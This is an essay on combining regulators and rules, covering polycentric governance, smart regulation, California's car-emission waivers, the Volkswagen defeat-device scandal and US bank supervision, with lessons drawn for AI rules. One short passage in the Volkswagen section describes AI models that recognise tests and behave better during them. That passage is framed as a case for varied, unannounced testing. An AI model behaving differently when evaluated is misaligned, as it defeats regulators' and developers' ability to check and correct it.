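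Part of this argument had good support. In laboratory experiments, people sharing a resource took too much when they were anonymous and isolated, but took less once they could talk, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises. The climate papers also cited places that had started to act. But the papers could not show that local actions would together be enough, or that trust built in small groups would extend to rival states.

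### Seven conditions

Carlisle's second chapter, written with Rebecca Gruby, reviews other scholars' claims for polycentric systems. Carlisle and Gruby find three main advantages: such systems adapt better to change, their rules fit local circumstances better, and redundancy limits the damage when a policy fails. They also list seven conditions that seem necessary or helpful.

| Condition | Advantages it mainly supports |
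|---|---|
| Authorities use different rules and methods | Adaptation, fit, redundancy |
| Authorities exist at several levels and across political boundaries | Fit, redundancy |
| Their powers reach as far as the problem does | Fit |
| Some general rules bind all of them | Adaptation |
| They have ways to deliberate and learn from one another | Adaptation, fit |
| People can hold them to account | Adaptation |
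| They have several ways of settling conflicts | Adaptation |

Carlisle and Gruby drew these conditions from existing research and did not test them together. They do not claim that the model suits anything other than natural resources. They stress the authorities' independence in practice over their formal independence. A central government can hand powers to a local body and still control it through funding or burdensome reporting requirements.

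The first condition is easy to overlook. Even when there are many authorities, they may all settle on the same policy. If that policy fails, no alternative is in place anywhere.

In the next chapter, Carlisle tests the model on a fishery in Palau, an island nation in the western Pacific. Two small states with fewer than 400 residents between them share a reef of roughly 1,500 square miles. Village communities and their traditional leaders used to govern the fishing, but state and national governments have since taken over much of that role, along with several conservation groups. Carlisle interviewed 103 people and concluded that the system had become more polycentric without delivering all the expected advantages. The governments and conservation groups had gained authority at the expense of the villages and their leaders. Fish had probably been declining for decades, so the case does not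 show that the extra layers caused the decline, but they did not stop it.

### Objections

One objection is that the evidence comes from settings where people can see results. Residents know whether an officer came when they called, and fishers notice a shrinking catch. Supporters can answer doubts about size by pointing to later studies that went beyond small communities, and Carlisle and Gruby cite comparative research in which polycentric systems adapted better than centralised ones. But the objection about visible results remains, because these studies also dealt with natural resources that people could monitor.

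Critics also say that dividing responsibility makes it hard to know whom to blame. Carlisle and Gruby describe a study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Citizens could not tell which body had failed them, and each body had reason to leave the work to the others. Sagan feared the same shirking among guards. The police agencies in the 80-area survey had largely avoided it by agreeing who would do what. But this gives up some of the redundancy, unless each body keeps a separate duty to check the others.

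A related worry is that having many venues favours those who have the resources to attend them all. Carlisle and Gruby cite research in which powerful groups used the forums linking different levels of government to steer information in their favour. Ostrom thought that several centres of power would make it easier to correct abuses, because a group that had captured one authority would still face the others. Her view fits best where every authority can block a product. If any one of them can approve it for the whole market, a group needs to capture only one, and forum shopping makes the problem worse.

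Finally, writers apply the word "polycentric" to almost any arrangement with several authorities. If they credit polycentricity when such an arrangement works and call it "mere fragmentation" when it fails, no evidence can count against the theory. The seven conditions help because a researcher can check most of them before knowing how a system performed. Carlisle and Gruby note that polycentric arrangements are common worldwide while natural resources continue to deteriorate, so many of them are probably working badly.

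### Does AI governance meet the conditions?

Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, calls AI governance polycentric in Elinor Ostrom's sense, meaning that it has several centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities and no final authority over all of them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles to the rules inside companies that use AI agents alongside human staff. Harré's argument is theoretical and concerns how a firm governs itself more than how separate authorities deal with one another. Gasser's description is more relevant here, but it does not establish that the centres work well together.

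The condition about levels is the easiest to meet. Gasser finds AI rules and initiatives everywhere from city governments to the United Nations. Approaches also differ. While the EU was drafting a comprehensive law, countries including the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore relied on guidelines or sector-specific rules.

Authorities also have many ways to learn from one another. Members of the US Congress talked to one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and NIST worked with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on a catalogue of AI tools and metrics. But learning can reduce the variety that makes it worthwhile. When New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, it took account of another authority, as the theory recommends, but left one fewer alternative to compare. Gasser also lists industry lobbying among the ways ideas travel between governments,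 so a rule may spread because companies prefer it rather than because it worked.

Whether an authority's powers cover the whole problem depends on the harm. A city that regulates hiring software can cover the local employers who use it and the people they reject. But no city or country can cover every model that might help someone make a pathogen. For the most serious risks, each authority is therefore in Pasadena's position, with powers that don't reach the whole problem, and the case for international bodies starts from that limit.

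General rules and ways of settling conflicts are strong within some territories and weak between them. American states share a constitution and EU members share a court, but the EU and China share nothing comparable. The Council of Europe's convention will supply some common rules once it takes effect, but only for states that ratify it.

Accountability is stronger in some parts of AI governance than in others. California's SB 53 has a single enforcer, so people know whom to blame if nobody enforces it. They have much less influence over the committees that write technical standards, which civil society groups find hard to join. If a company followed a standard, passed an audit and still caused harm, the company, the auditor and the regulator could each blame the others.

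Of the conditions found in policing and fisheries, visible results may be the hardest to reproduce in AI governance. When a chatbot gives wrong information about voting, or a hiring tool rejects good applicants, someone can measure the errors and compare jurisdictions. Very rare disasters don't provide enough data for this. If one state has a useless rule against AI-assisted epidemics and another has an excellent one, both will report no such epidemics for years, and neither can tell from those results which rule to copy. They would have to learn from test results, near misses and incident reports instead, which they can compare only if they define incidents similarly and share what they find.

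## Which combinations of rules strengthen each other, and which cancel out?

Ostrom and her colleagues mostly compared authorities. In the 1990s three scholars of regulation, Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair, compared the tools that authorities use on environmental problems and asked which of them work well together. Their 1998 book, *Smart Regulation*, gave its name to the theory that regulation works best as a chosen mix of complementary instruments and enforcers.

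The case for combining regulatory tools starts from the weaknesses of each. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair describe direct regulation as dependable when enforced, but inflexible and often inefficient. Taxes and tradable permits tend to cut pollution more cheaply but less dependably. Voluntary programmes and public information are cheap and unintrusive, but unreliable on their own.

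The same chapter warns against "smorgasbordism", the mistake of using every available tool in the belief that a mix of tools is better than one. Firms can cope with only so many requirements, each tool costs public money to run, and some tools interfere with others. A regulator should therefore choose the smallest set of tools that achieves its goal. Occasionally a single tool, such as a ban on making a highly toxic chemical, is enough.

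### The three-sided pyramid

The theory builds on John Braithwaite's *enforcement pyramid*. A regulator begins at the base with persuasion. If a firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally takes away the firm's licence at the top. Starting with persuasion costs less, causes less resentment, and leaves regulators more time for the firms that refuse to cooperate.

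Braithwaite's pyramid had one side, the state. *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair's later summary of the theory, describes two more, which are self-regulation by industry and pressure from outsiders such as banks, insurers, customers and campaigners. When one enforcer runs out of options, another can take over higher up the pyramid.

A rule can be much more effective when it involves outsiders the regulated company depends on. Gunningham and Sinclair cite research by Ronald Mitchell on a treaty that required states to penalise deliberate oil spills at sea. The penalties had almost no effect, partly because officials could rarely tell who had spilled the oil. A later rule required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Tanker owners depended on shipbuilders, insurers and the societies that certify ships, none of which had an interest in helping them evade the rule. It was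 a great success, although the equipment was expensive.

Some tools can't be used to escalate enforcement gradually. A pollution tax applies at the same rate whether or not a firm cooperates. A bank can advise a company before lending to it, but afterwards its only real threat may be to call in the loan, which is too drastic for a minor breach. Where steps are missing, Gunningham and Sinclair want the government to provide them or help someone else do so.

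### The inspector that could not close a plant

Their main example of one enforcer handing over to another comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, because an accident at one company would hurt them all. Its inspectors knew the industry well. But INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office.

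Gunningham and Sinclair, drawing on Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), report that some plants ignored INPO's advice, peer pressure and shaming. After five years of frustration, INPO turned to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut a plant down. Gunningham and Sinclair call the NRC the "gorilla in the closet" and conclude that even this very successful scheme of self-regulation depended on it.

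Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were less orderly. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a letter that the president of the company running the plant sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's top executives. They returned in December 1985, sooner than usual, and put the plant in their lowest category. In June 1986 the NRC also criticised managers for their "defensive attitude", and its chairman later met the chief executive in private. The company drew up improvement plans, but they did not fix the underlying problems.

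In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the plant's operators more professional. The engineers tried to get managers to deal with misconduct, failed, and reported it to the NRC. The NRC confirmed that people had seen control room operators sleeping on duty (Murley, 1988, *Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*), and ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

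Pate's chronology attributes the shutdown to the engineers' reports, though some accounts credit INPO's warnings. INPO took its sharpest step after the shutdown, in January 1988, when Pate told the company's board that its senior managers were responsible and asked the company to send his letter to the NRC and the plant's insurer and co-owners. Austin resigned within weeks, and the chairman retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, an advocacy group, links both departures to INPO's criticism.

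Peach Bottom is better evidence for combining enforcers than for escalating enforcement step by step. INPO knew early on that the plant was in trouble but could not close it. The NRC had the power to close the plant and did so after confirming specific misconduct, which it had learned about from people neither body had sent.

Enforcers that work together can also come to rely on each other. GAO found that the NRC had decided against issuing a safety notice about 12 times in two years because INPO had already reported on the matter. INPO's reports warned the industry but, unlike the NRC's notices, were not public, so the public may not have been warned.

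The NRC now relies more on the industry. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chair has justified plans such as reducing inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Yet several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one was in INPO's programme for suppliers. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). If the NRC inspects less because INPO inspects thoroughly, plants outside INPO will get less scrutiny from both.

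### Promises above the legal minimum

Gunningham and Sinclair argue that some pairs of tools strengthen each other in any setting, some interfere with each other, and some do either depending on the setting. Their example of a good pair is a legal limit on pollution combined with a voluntary programme that aims to go beyond what the law requires.

In the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, companies volunteered to release fewer toxic chemicals than the law allowed, often at substantial cost, while the existing legal limits stayed in force. Suppose the law allows each factory to release 100 tonnes a year, and one factory pledges to release only 60. A rival that pledges nothing must still stay within 100. Without the legal limit, the rival could release 150 tonnes and undercut the factory that kept its pledge.

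Gunningham and Sinclair credit 33/50 with improvements that neither tool would have produced alone. But companies that volunteer may already have planned to cut their releases, so a fall in their releases doesn't by itself show that the programme caused it.

If the law bars a factory from releasing more than 100 tonnes, a pledge by the factory to stay within that limit only repeats the law. Gunningham and Sinclair call such a combination duplicative at best and counterproductive at worst. Their judgement concerns what the two tools require and doesn't account for the redundancy that a second, independent enforcer could add.

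Voluntary programmes add little to a rule that requires a particular technology, because a firm either installs the equipment or doesn't. They work better with rules about internal procedures, which outsiders find hard to enforce unless managers believe in them.

### A rule laid over a price

The standard example of a bad combination is a prescriptive rule added to a price on pollution. The price lets each firm choose between cutting pollution and paying, so firms that can cut it cheaply do so and the others pay. A rule that tells each firm what equipment to install, or how much it may emit, removes that choice.

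Suppose a government issues 100 permits, each for one tonne of emissions, and divides them equally between two factories that would otherwise emit 60 tonnes each. Together they must cut 20 tonnes. Cutting a tonne costs Factory A €20 and Factory B €80. If they can trade, A makes the whole cut and sells its spare permits to B. Now suppose a new rule requires B to install equipment that cuts its emissions by 10 tonnes. B needs 10 fewer permits, so A keeps the 10 it would have sold and cuts 10 tonnes less, leaving total emissions unchanged.

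| | Factory A emits | Factory B emits | Total emissions | Cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits alone | 40 | 60 | 100 | €400 |
| Permits and a rule for B | 50 | 50 | 100 | €1,000 |

The rule makes the cuts two and a half times as expensive without reducing total emissions. The same happens if the factories are in different countries that share the cap. A national measure that saves 10 tonnes frees 10 permits for use elsewhere, so total emissions stay at 100 tonnes. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing emissions down in one place raises them in another. The two rules conflict even though firms can obey both, because the cap defeats the purpose of the national measure.

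A carbon tax doesn't cap total emissions, so adding an equipment rule can reduce them further, though usually at a higher cost than raising the tax. Gunningham and Sinclair also make an exception for pollution that mainly harms people nearby. If chemicals run off into a river, a strict local limit may be worth the extra cost even if a wider trading scheme already caps the total.

The EU launched its emissions trading system in 2005, and member states have added measures of their own, such as closing coal plants. Since 2019, a reserve has adjusted the supply of permits. According to Perino, Willner and colleagues, one of its purposes is to make the system work better alongside these other policies. The reserve takes in permits when more than 833 million are in circulation and releases some when there are fewer than 400 million (*A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve*,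 2026). The EU later added a rule that cancels any permits in the reserve above 400 million.

When a country closes a coal plant, the unused permits add to the number in circulation. The reserve then holds back more of the permits due for auction, and the EU cancels some of them, so the cap shrinks. The Kleinman Center's *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce* gives an example in which the EU cancels four of every ten extra permits. At that rate, a national measure that cuts 10 tonnes under a cap of 100 lowers total emissions to 96, because other emitters use the remaining six permits.

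The share changes over time, and the relief was not expected to last, as the title of Perino (2018), *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, indicates. Bruninx and Ovaere point out that a reserve governed by the number of permits will always leave some of the waterbed effect, while one governed by the permit price would not.

The EU is now close to ending the cancellation of surplus permits. In April, the European Commission proposed keeping them as a buffer (*EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains that this would leave more permits to release in the next decade if the market needs them. By 18 November, negotiators had reached a provisional agreement that Parliament and the Council still had to adopt, according to an AI-generated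 tracker, BILL·legislative alert's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026). Whether the cap and a national measure work together depends on this rule. If the change takes effect, closing a coal plant may only shift emissions elsewhere and to a later date.

### Keeping a tool in reserve

Two tools that interfere with each other can still be useful if the second takes effect only after the first has failed. Gunningham and Sinclair compare the threats that three governments used to back up voluntary agreements with industry. The US plan for greenhouse gases only implied that legislation might follow. New Zealand's government said it would introduce a carbon tax if industry missed specified targets. Australia, which was phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, put the threat into law, so that tradable quotas would start automatically if industry fell short.

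Australia's threat would have been the hardest for companies to lobby away, because a later government would have had to amend the law to remove it. It also left a margin for error, since the quotas would start well before the country broke its international commitments. New Zealand's threat was just as explicit but depended on whichever government was in power.

A backup tool helps only if someone notices that the first one has failed. Gunningham and Sinclair therefore recommend several sources of warning, including random inspections, independent auditors and whistleblowers.

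### Where gradual escalation is too slow

Gunningham and Sinclair also say the pyramid doesn't fit where a regulator can inspect a small firm only once in many years, because it may never get the chance to escalate. Gradual escalation is also unsuitable where harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, since a species may be extinct, or a nuclear plant may have exploded, before the regulator finds out how much pressure was needed. For such risks, they recommend using several instruments at once, including a legal minimum.

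By this standard, Peach Bottom was a success, but an uncomfortable one. More than two years passed between INPO's warning and the shutdown. One person told the company's investigators that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion. Operators slept on duty even though the NRC's binding rules applied throughout.

When regulators use several instruments at once, they can no longer fix a bad combination by holding one back, so they have to work out which instruments are compatible before anything goes wrong.

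Other scholars doubt that regulators can choose so freely. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that the theory neglected the institutions regulators work in, the different reasons firms have for breaking rules, and the need to measure results and adapt. A regulator may want to use a tax, for example, but have no power to impose one. Van Gossum and colleagues (2010) proposed first ruling out the mixes that would fail given a country's political habits, existing policies and division of powers, then choosing among the rest.

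Gunningham and Sinclair welcomed that proposal as a way to make their theory more practical. They complained that governments had adopted the name "smart regulation" but picked whichever tools suited their politics, and were reluctant to move up the pyramid for fear of offending business.

The classification of combinations also relies more on reasoning and selected examples than on systematic tests. Calling a pair of policies good or bad in all circumstances is a strong claim, and the EU's permits show that one design detail can change how well two policies work together.

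### Three pairs of AI rules

Gunningham and Sinclair expected their approach to work in other areas of social regulation. In AI, a developer's safety framework resembles the voluntary pledge and a statute resembles the legal limit, so the two should work best together when the statute sets a minimum and the framework goes further. California's SB 53 instead holds large developers to the frameworks they write themselves, so it mainly adds the enforcer that INPO lacked.

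The drawback is that developers have a reason to promise less. Suppose a company is considering a pledge to test its models for five dangers, while its rivals test for three. If it could be fined for skipping any of the five tests, its lawyers may advise it to promise only three. A law that required and enforced only those three tests would remove this disincentive, but nobody could then enforce the pledge to run the other two. Legislators have to decide whether being able to enforce promises is worth getting more modest ones.

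A process standard and a performance rule are a more promising pair. A process standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI work. A performance rule would set a result that a model must achieve in a test, such as refusing 99% of a set of requests for help with biological weapons. A company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model, and the test may reveal it. A careful risk assessment might, in turn, find dangers that the test doesn't cover in a model that passes it.

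This advantage disappears if the regulator accepts a certificate for good procedures as proof that the model meets the performance rule, because nobody checks the model itself. The two would also interfere with each other if the standard prescribed a particular safety technique, because developers would lose the freedom to find a better way of reaching 99%, much as Factory B lost the freedom to buy permits.

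Disclosure and liability can help or hinder each other. Gunningham and Sinclair report that American investors began to factor toxic releases into share prices only when the government made companies disclose them. Incident reports from AI developers could likewise help injured people prove their case and help insurers set premiums. But if every report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, the company has a reason to investigate less and write vaguely. Keeping reports confidential, as INPO does, may make companies more candid, but it leaves the public less informed. Rules could instead require specific facts, such as the date of an incident and what the model did, and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

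Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A disclosure can prevent the worst accidents only if it reaches someone with the power to act in time, as the engineers' reports from Peach Bottom did.

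## What happened when California set its own car emission standards?

The United States has had two sets of car emission standards, one Californian and one national, for more than half a century. California wrote the country's first vehicle emission standards in the 1960s to deal with its smog, and Congress then had to decide what to do about a state that already had its own.

The Air Quality Act of 1967 relied on *preemption*, in which national law displaces state law. Preemption can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. The act set a ceiling by barring states from writing their own emission standards for new vehicles and from requiring their own certification or inspection before a vehicle's first sale. But California's members of Congress negotiated an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver*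 (2025). The national regulator, now the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), must waive the ban for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had done so.

California has to find that its standards, taken together, protect people at least as well as the national ones. The EPA can refuse a waiver on three grounds: that this finding is arbitrary, that California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the part of the federal act on matters such as feasibility, cost and lead time.

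### Two rulebooks

In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards. The U.S. Code section *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* requires such a state to have an approved clean-air plan and to copy California's standards exactly, and both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. A 1990 amendment forbids these states from doing anything that would create a "third vehicle", meaning one that differs from a car certified in California.

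A carmaker therefore has to meet at most two sets of standards, however many states want stricter rules. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of new car registrations, according to the Congressional Research Service. If each of them could have written its own version instead of having to copy California's, carmakers might have had to meet nearly 20 sets of standards.

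The limit works best for a standard that every car must meet, because a car that passes in California passes in all the adopting states. It works less well for a standard that applies to the average of a company's sales. Suppose two states each require that a company's new cars emit no more than 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile on average. If buyers in one state prefer small cars and buyers in the other prefer pickups, the company can offer the same models in both and comply in only one. Carmakers made a similar complaint about California's greenhouse gas standards. Regulators can ease the problem by letting a company pool its sales across the adopting states.

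### From California to the country

Congress made the exception because California had unusual smog and because the state could test standards for the rest of the country. John Moss, one of California's representatives, called the state "a unique laboratory".

Several Californian rules became national ones. California limited exhaust emissions starting with 1966 models, and the federal government did so starting with 1968 models. California required on-board diagnostics, the computers that warn a driver when emission controls fail, starting with 1988 models, and federal rules followed in the mid-1990s. The federal government might have adopted similar rules even without California. Congress also pushed for cleaner cars, and in 1970 it ordered cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants.

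The link is clearer for greenhouse gases. California passed the first state law limiting these emissions from new cars in 2002, adopted the detailed rules in 2004 and asked for a waiver in 2005. The EPA refused in 2008, then granted it in 2009 under a new president. That year, in a deal with the carmakers and the federal government, California agreed to treat cars that met new federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own, and the carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuit. The federal standards followed in May 2010 and covered models from 2012, so a company could build one fleet for the whole country.

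California's rule had much of its effect while it was still separate from the national one. It gave carmakers a reason to accept a stricter national standard, since the alternative was to meet two different standards.

### Dirtier cars elsewhere

The best evidence against this kind of divergence comes from *Impacts of State-Level Limits on Greenhouse Gases per Mile* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009), an economic study of what would happen if California's greenhouse gas limits stayed stricter than the national rules. The analysis starts from federal fuel economy rules, which require the cars each manufacturer sells nationwide to meet a standard on average. A limit on greenhouse gases per mile works much like a fuel economy standard, because burning a gallon of petrol releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide.

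Suppose a company sells 100 cars, 40 of them in states with the stricter limit, and the national rule limits its cars to an average of 300 grams per mile. If the 40 cars must now average 270 grams, the other 60 can average 320, and the national average is still 300. The company has an incentive to do this where buyers want larger cars. The increase in the other states then cancels the entire saving in the strict ones, much as permits freed in one country are used in another under Europe's emissions cap. Economists call such offsetting increases *leakage*.

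Leakage can also happen through used cars. A stricter limit raises the price of new cars, especially large ones, so some buyers choose used cars, and owners keep old cars on the road longer.

To estimate both effects, Goulder and colleagues simulated the American car market from 2009 to 2020. In the simulation, manufacturers choose their prices and the mix of cars they sell, and consumers choose what to buy. The central case assumes that states with 41.5% of the market adopt California's limits. Leakage is close to 100% in the short run and stays above 80% throughout the period. About two thirds of it comes from the interaction with the federal average and one third from used cars.

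Only the first part of the leakage comes from having two levels of rules. The used-car effect would follow from any standard that covers only new cars, including a national one. If leakage is 80%, overlap between the state and federal rules cancels about 53% of the savings, and the used-car effect cancels another 27%. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) later estimated how prices affect owners' decisions to scrap cars, and put the loss through used cars at 13–23% of the fuel savings expected from fuel economy standards.

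The economists' estimate of the total loss changed as they revised their work. In a later version, *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (2009), Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem put the loss at 70–80% of the reductions from new cars in the adopting states. In another version, they put leakage at around 70% and estimated that each gallon saved costs about 72% more than it would under an equivalent tightening of the federal standard. In the journal article, *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations* (2012), they concluded that counting the offsets roughly doubles the cost of each ton of emissions avoided.

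These are forecasts from a model, and the 2009 deal removed most of the situation they describe before anyone could check them over a full decade. The model also projects federal rules forward from existing legislation, so it leaves out any benefit from California pushing the national standard up, which may have been the largest effect. If California's threat brought a strict national standard forward by even a few years, the gain could exceed the leakage.

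Leakage also depends on how the federal rule is written. In separate work, Goulder and a co-author find that the problem usually disappears if federal policy sets a price on emissions or doesn't let manufacturers average across states. It also weakens if the federal standard is so loose that manufacturers would meet it anyway, because the standard wasn't limiting their sales of dirtier cars. Leakage matters less for smog than for greenhouse gases. Moving a dirty car from Los Angeles to rural Nevada doesn't help the climate, but it still makes the air in Los Angeles cleaner.

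### The Volkswagen road tests

Volkswagen also unintentionally tested the two-regulator system as a form of redundancy. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog.

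A car sold in California needed approval from both the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Both relied on the same kind of laboratory test and on data from the manufacturer, so they shared a weakness and kept certifying these cars for about six years. American regulators had reason to know about the weakness, since several makers of diesel truck engines had paid in 1998 to settle charges of using similar software.

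The discovery came from outsiders. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to compare the on-road emissions of American and European diesels, and expected the American cars to do well. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment in 2013 and drove them on California roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted five to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below it. Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them at CARB's laboratory.

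The university published its results in May 2014, and CARB and the EPA questioned Volkswagen. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. In 2015 CARB staff tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, found that emissions were still too high, and changed the laboratory test in ways the software had not been written to recognise. The regulators then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation. On 3 September the company admitted to installing the software, and on 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

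California mattered here because it had a second regulator with its own engineers, laboratory and power to refuse approval. That power came from the waiver system, because the 1967 act otherwise forbids a state to require its own certification. California's stricter rules had little to do with the outcome, since its limit on nitrogen oxides for these cars was about the same as the federal one.

### One approval for all of Europe

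Most of the affected cars were in Europe, which had many more regulators. Each EU member state had an approval authority, and a manufacturer could choose among them. Once one authority approved a model, every other member state had to accept it. This is *mutual recognition*, accepting compliance with another authority's rule as compliance with one's own. It spared manufacturers repeating the same test in 28 countries, but it also meant each model needed only one approval, from an authority the manufacturer chose and paid fees to. In general, only that authority could withdraw the approval.

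Europe had evidence of the problem before the United States did. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted, on average, two to four times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. European law already banned software that defeats emission controls, but officials mostly blamed the high road emissions on an undemanding laboratory test and spent years negotiating a better one. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2017 that neither the Commission nor national authorities had looked for illegal software, though it found no evidence that they had known about Volkswagen's software before September 2015.

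Europe had the different test but no second authority ready to act on it, while the United States had a second authority that for years used the same test as the first. Volkswagen was caught when a second authority acted on the results of a different test. The comparison supports the earlier arithmetic on shared weaknesses. It also suggests that finding a failure does little good unless someone with power over the product is willing to pursue it.

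CARB also had less reason than European regulators to protect diesel carmakers. Diesels made up only a few per cent of the American car market, Volkswagen was a foreign company, and California had no large diesel industry. In Europe, diesels were about half of new car sales, and several of the governments that supervised approvals were home to large manufacturers. A European regulator with CARB's laboratory might still have hesitated. One scandal also can't show how often a second regulator catches what the first misses, because the cases that both miss don't become scandals.

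The EU then introduced road tests for new models in 2017. Since September 2020, the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Manufacturers can still choose which authority to apply to, but that authority's decision is no longer final.

### Waivers under attack

California needs a federal waiver to set its own car emission standards. For decades, getting one was close to a formality, until the state sought to regulate greenhouse gases. Since 1967 the EPA has granted all but one of more than 100 requests, a count that includes minor amendments. It refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008, arguing that these gases spread evenly around the world, so California had no special local need to control them. The Obama administration rejected that reasoning in 2009. The first Trump administration revived it and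 withdrew a waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored the waiver in 2022.

The 2019 withdrawal of California's waiver exposed a weakness in the rule that limits states to two choices. At the time, 14 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted California's greenhouse gas standards. The Congressional Research Service notes that they all lost the authority to enforce those standards at the same time, because they could only copy a standard for which California held a waiver. Requiring these standards to be identical to California's keeps costs down for manufacturers, but it also means that one legal decision can block them all.

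In February 2025 the second Trump administration's EPA used a different method, sending Congress three waivers for rules on zero-emission cars, zero-emission trucks and nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Congress's audit office said the act did not cover waivers because they were not regulations, and the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly agreed. Congress cancelled all three anyway, including the one that would have let California end sales of new petrol-only cars from 2035. California sued, and the case was still pending in September 2026.

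In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. A federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the move on 2 September, writing that the agency could not call the waivers rules when dealing with Congress while ignoring the consequences of that label (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The California Attorney General's Office called the reclassification an unlawful attempt to get round the normal procedure (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). The administration appealed on 15 September. If it wins, Shepardson reports, California could indefinitely lose its power to regulate tailpipe emissions, and a later president could not easily give it back (2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions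 rules*).

The rules for the same model year have changed with the presidency. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so these changes burden them regardless of how strict either standard is. They may find two stable sets of rules easier to work with than one that might not last.

### What carries over to AI

AI legislators could use the waiver system as a compromise between one national rule and 50 state ones. Congress could set a national standard, let one or a few states go further, and allow the rest to adopt either version but not write a third. This would keep an alternative in use and limit the number of rules developers have to follow. The argument that California has special local needs would be hard to make for AI, though, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is no more dangerous in Los Angeles than in Ohio. The case for letting California differ on catastrophic risk has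 to rest on the value of trying different rules and having a second enforcer.

The kind of leakage Goulder and colleagues describe is less likely for AI because it depends on a national average, and no American law lets a developer offset a safe model in one state with a riskier one in another. Developers also tend to release the same model across the country, so a test that California requires before release can protect people in Texas too. Developers can still withhold a product or feature from a strict jurisdiction and sell it elsewhere, but that doesn't make the version sold elsewhere more dangerous than before.

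Volkswagen's software has a closer counterpart in AI models that recognise when they are being tested, which developers and outside researchers have observed. If such a model behaves better during tests, it can pass every evaluation that resembles the ones it has learned to recognise. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception on purpose, but a model might learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. Two regulators who run the same published tests could both be fooled, as the EPA and CARB were in 2013. At least one of them needs to watch how models behave in ordinary use, or to vary its tests without notice, as CARB eventually did.

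Outsiders will find it harder to check AI models than cars. The West Virginia engineers tested three cars on the road with portable equipment, without needing Volkswagen's permission, and could compare their readings with a legal limit in grams. Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access, and for many of the most serious dangers there is no agreed unit for measuring how far a model exceeds a limit.

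## What happens when banks have two supervisors, or can choose one?

European carmakers could choose which authority approved their cars, while cars sold in California needed approval from two regulators. American banking combines the two arrangements. A bank chooses its supervisors by choosing its charter, the licence that lets it operate, and a bank with a state charter has two supervisors.

Since 1863, banks have been able to get a charter from either the federal government or a state. Before Congress changed the system in 2010, the choice worked like this:

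| Type of bank | Supervisors |
|---|---|
| National bank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) |
| State bank that joins the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) |
| Other state bank | State banking department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) |
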